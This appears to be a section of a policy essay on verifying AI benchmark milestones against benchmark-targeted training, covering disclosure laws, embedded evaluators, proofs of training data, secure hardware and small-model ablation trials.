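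The template is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others protect their rights, and it is too coarse for checking a milestone. It uses size to determine which sources must be named, and benchmarks are small. GSM8K takes up a few megabytes, so a provider could train on it many times without reaching a threshold for naming it. A million generated puzzles would count as synthetic data, and a summary could identify the model that wrote them without mentioning puzzles.

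California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. Developers must state, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how many data points it contains, and how it serves the system's intended purpose. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they need not explain what it was for, which is what someone judging a milestone would most want to know.

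The summaries can still help a little, because a company that publicly denies using synthetic data takes a legal risk if it has generated millions of puzzles. As a condition of testing, an organizer could also ask for a more specific statement that lists every dataset containing the benchmark's items, its format or material generated from its description. Few companies could give a complete answer about web text, but companies should know what data they made or bought.

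### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An independent evaluator working inside a company could check such a statement. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit such evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The proposal concerns the pace and safety of AI development, so the evaluators may have no mandate to investigate benchmark scores. But with the access they need for safety work, they could also answer many questions about a milestone.

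An embedded evaluator, unlike an outsider, could search the training data for test items and similar items. The evaluator could also read the company's orders to data suppliers, look for a team assigned to a particular benchmark, and ask how often the company had scored unfinished versions of the model on the public items. A company that had built a generator for ARC-style games would struggle to hide it from someone with full access, because the work needs staff, computing time and storage for the results.

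An evaluator's report is little more trustworthy than the company's own word if the company chooses which files the evaluator sees or can block publication. A contract can keep even a sponsor's existence secret, as happened with FrontierMath. For a milestone, the evaluator needs the right to publish a finding that the company complied, that it didn't, or that the available records are insufficient to tell.

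### Proofs of training data

A developer could instead offer evidence that doesn't depend on trusting an inspector's general impression. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), call this a proof of training data. It is a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. In outline, it could work as follows:

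1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It records the data used between checkpoints and their order.
2. It computes a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposits the hashes with a third party.
3. After training, it gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier confirms that they match the hashes.
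4. The verifier picks some stretches of training at random, repeats them with the declared data, and checks that each ends close to the next checkpoint.
5. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that the developer says it has just processed, because models temporarily remember recent examples.

The last check takes little compute because it only requires running the model. It can expose a developer who lists data they never used. Hidden extra data is the greater worry for a milestone, and the main protection against it is to repeat some of the training.

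Suppose a training run is divided into 1,000 stretches and the developer hid puzzle practice in ten of them. If the verifier repeats 20 stretches, at 2% of the cost of the run, it has about an 18% chance of picking at least one of the ten. To raise that chance to 95%, it has to repeat about 260. For a run that cost a billion dollars, this raises the cost of checking from $20 million to $260 million.

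A developer could also spread the practice thinly over the whole run. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so even an honest repeat of the run produces slightly different weights, and the verifier has to tolerate small differences. A small amount of hidden data might change the weights too little to exceed that tolerance. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, far smaller than current commercial models.

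The procedure also requires the developer to show its data to the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using cryptography to show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes such a system for training. For an image network with ten million parameters, a proof took 130 milliseconds to check, but producing it took about 15 minutes for every training step. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and leading language models are thousands of times larger than this network.

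### Secure hardware

Special chips could produce the record with much less overhead. The manufacturer places a secret key in each chip. The chip runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It computes hashes of the program and its data and signs them with the key. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and conclude that this program processed this data. If the chips signed every stage of training, the developer would have a record that it couldn't easily rewrite.

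During the test, the same hardware could confirm that the model is the one the developer froze months earlier. It could also let an organizer send private test items to a closed model without the developer being able to read them.

Nvidia's H100 chip already has a protected mode, called confidential computing. Zhu and colleagues found in a 2024 study that it typically slowed language models by less than 7%. But they measured models answering requests, and training on thousands of chips puts much more load on the links between them. No leading AI company is known to have published a signed record of a complete frontier training run.

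The hardware also has to be secure against its owner. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from protected systems on Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and physical access to the memory. A company that runs its own data center has that access. Inspectors could seal or watch the machines, but then the proof would again rely partly on people.

Both methods cover only the training that the developer submits to them. A developer could target the benchmark on separate machines, for example by trying thousands of data mixtures on small models and choosing the mixture that scored best. The signed record of the final run would be accurate but would omit those trials.

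### Data chosen for the test

Suppose an organizer overcomes all these problems and obtains a complete record, which shows that the company trained its model on two million generated grid games, beginning a month after ARC-AGI-3 came out. The company says the games teach a model to explore unfamiliar software. Its engineers may believe this, and they may also have wanted a better score. The record shows what the company trained the model on and when, but not why it chose those games.

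Ordinary web text is harder to judge. Some developers select documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Each document they keep could be a normal page about chemistry or law that never refers to the test. To learn that a benchmark had guided the choice, an inspector would have to find the selection program or the log of experiments that led to it. A company that wanted to hide its purpose could instead select documents by their similarity to a textbook that resembles the benchmark.

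The TPC and SPEC both faced this problem. The TPC's ban refers to an implementation's "primary purpose", but its eight questions mostly concern facts that outsiders can check, such as whether customers use the product. SPEC's 1.75% test measures whether the method helps an independent program and doesn't mention purpose. This suits the definition of task-specific engineering, which also depends on how far a gain spreads rather than on what the developers wanted.

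An AI company could apply the same idea by training two small models with its usual recipe, one with the disputed data and one without. Suppose training on the grid games adds 20 points on a private set of ARC-style games. If it also adds 12 points on tests of unfamiliar software, much of the gain is general. If it adds only one point there, the organizer should discount the score, even if the company's explanation is sincere. SPEC's rule would be too generous here, since a developer can nearly always find one other task that improves slightly. The organizer should instead choose the comparison tasks and look at the average gain across them.

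This trial takes far less computing power than retraining the full model, and an embedded evaluator could supervise it. But it assumes that data affects small and large models in much the same way. A large model might learn a general skill from the games where a small one learns only their format, and the trial would then understate how far the gain spreads. Or the large model might already have the general skill from other training and learn only the format from the games, and the trial would then overstate the spread. The company could repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the pattern changes, but this still wouldn't test a full-sized model trained without the disputed data.
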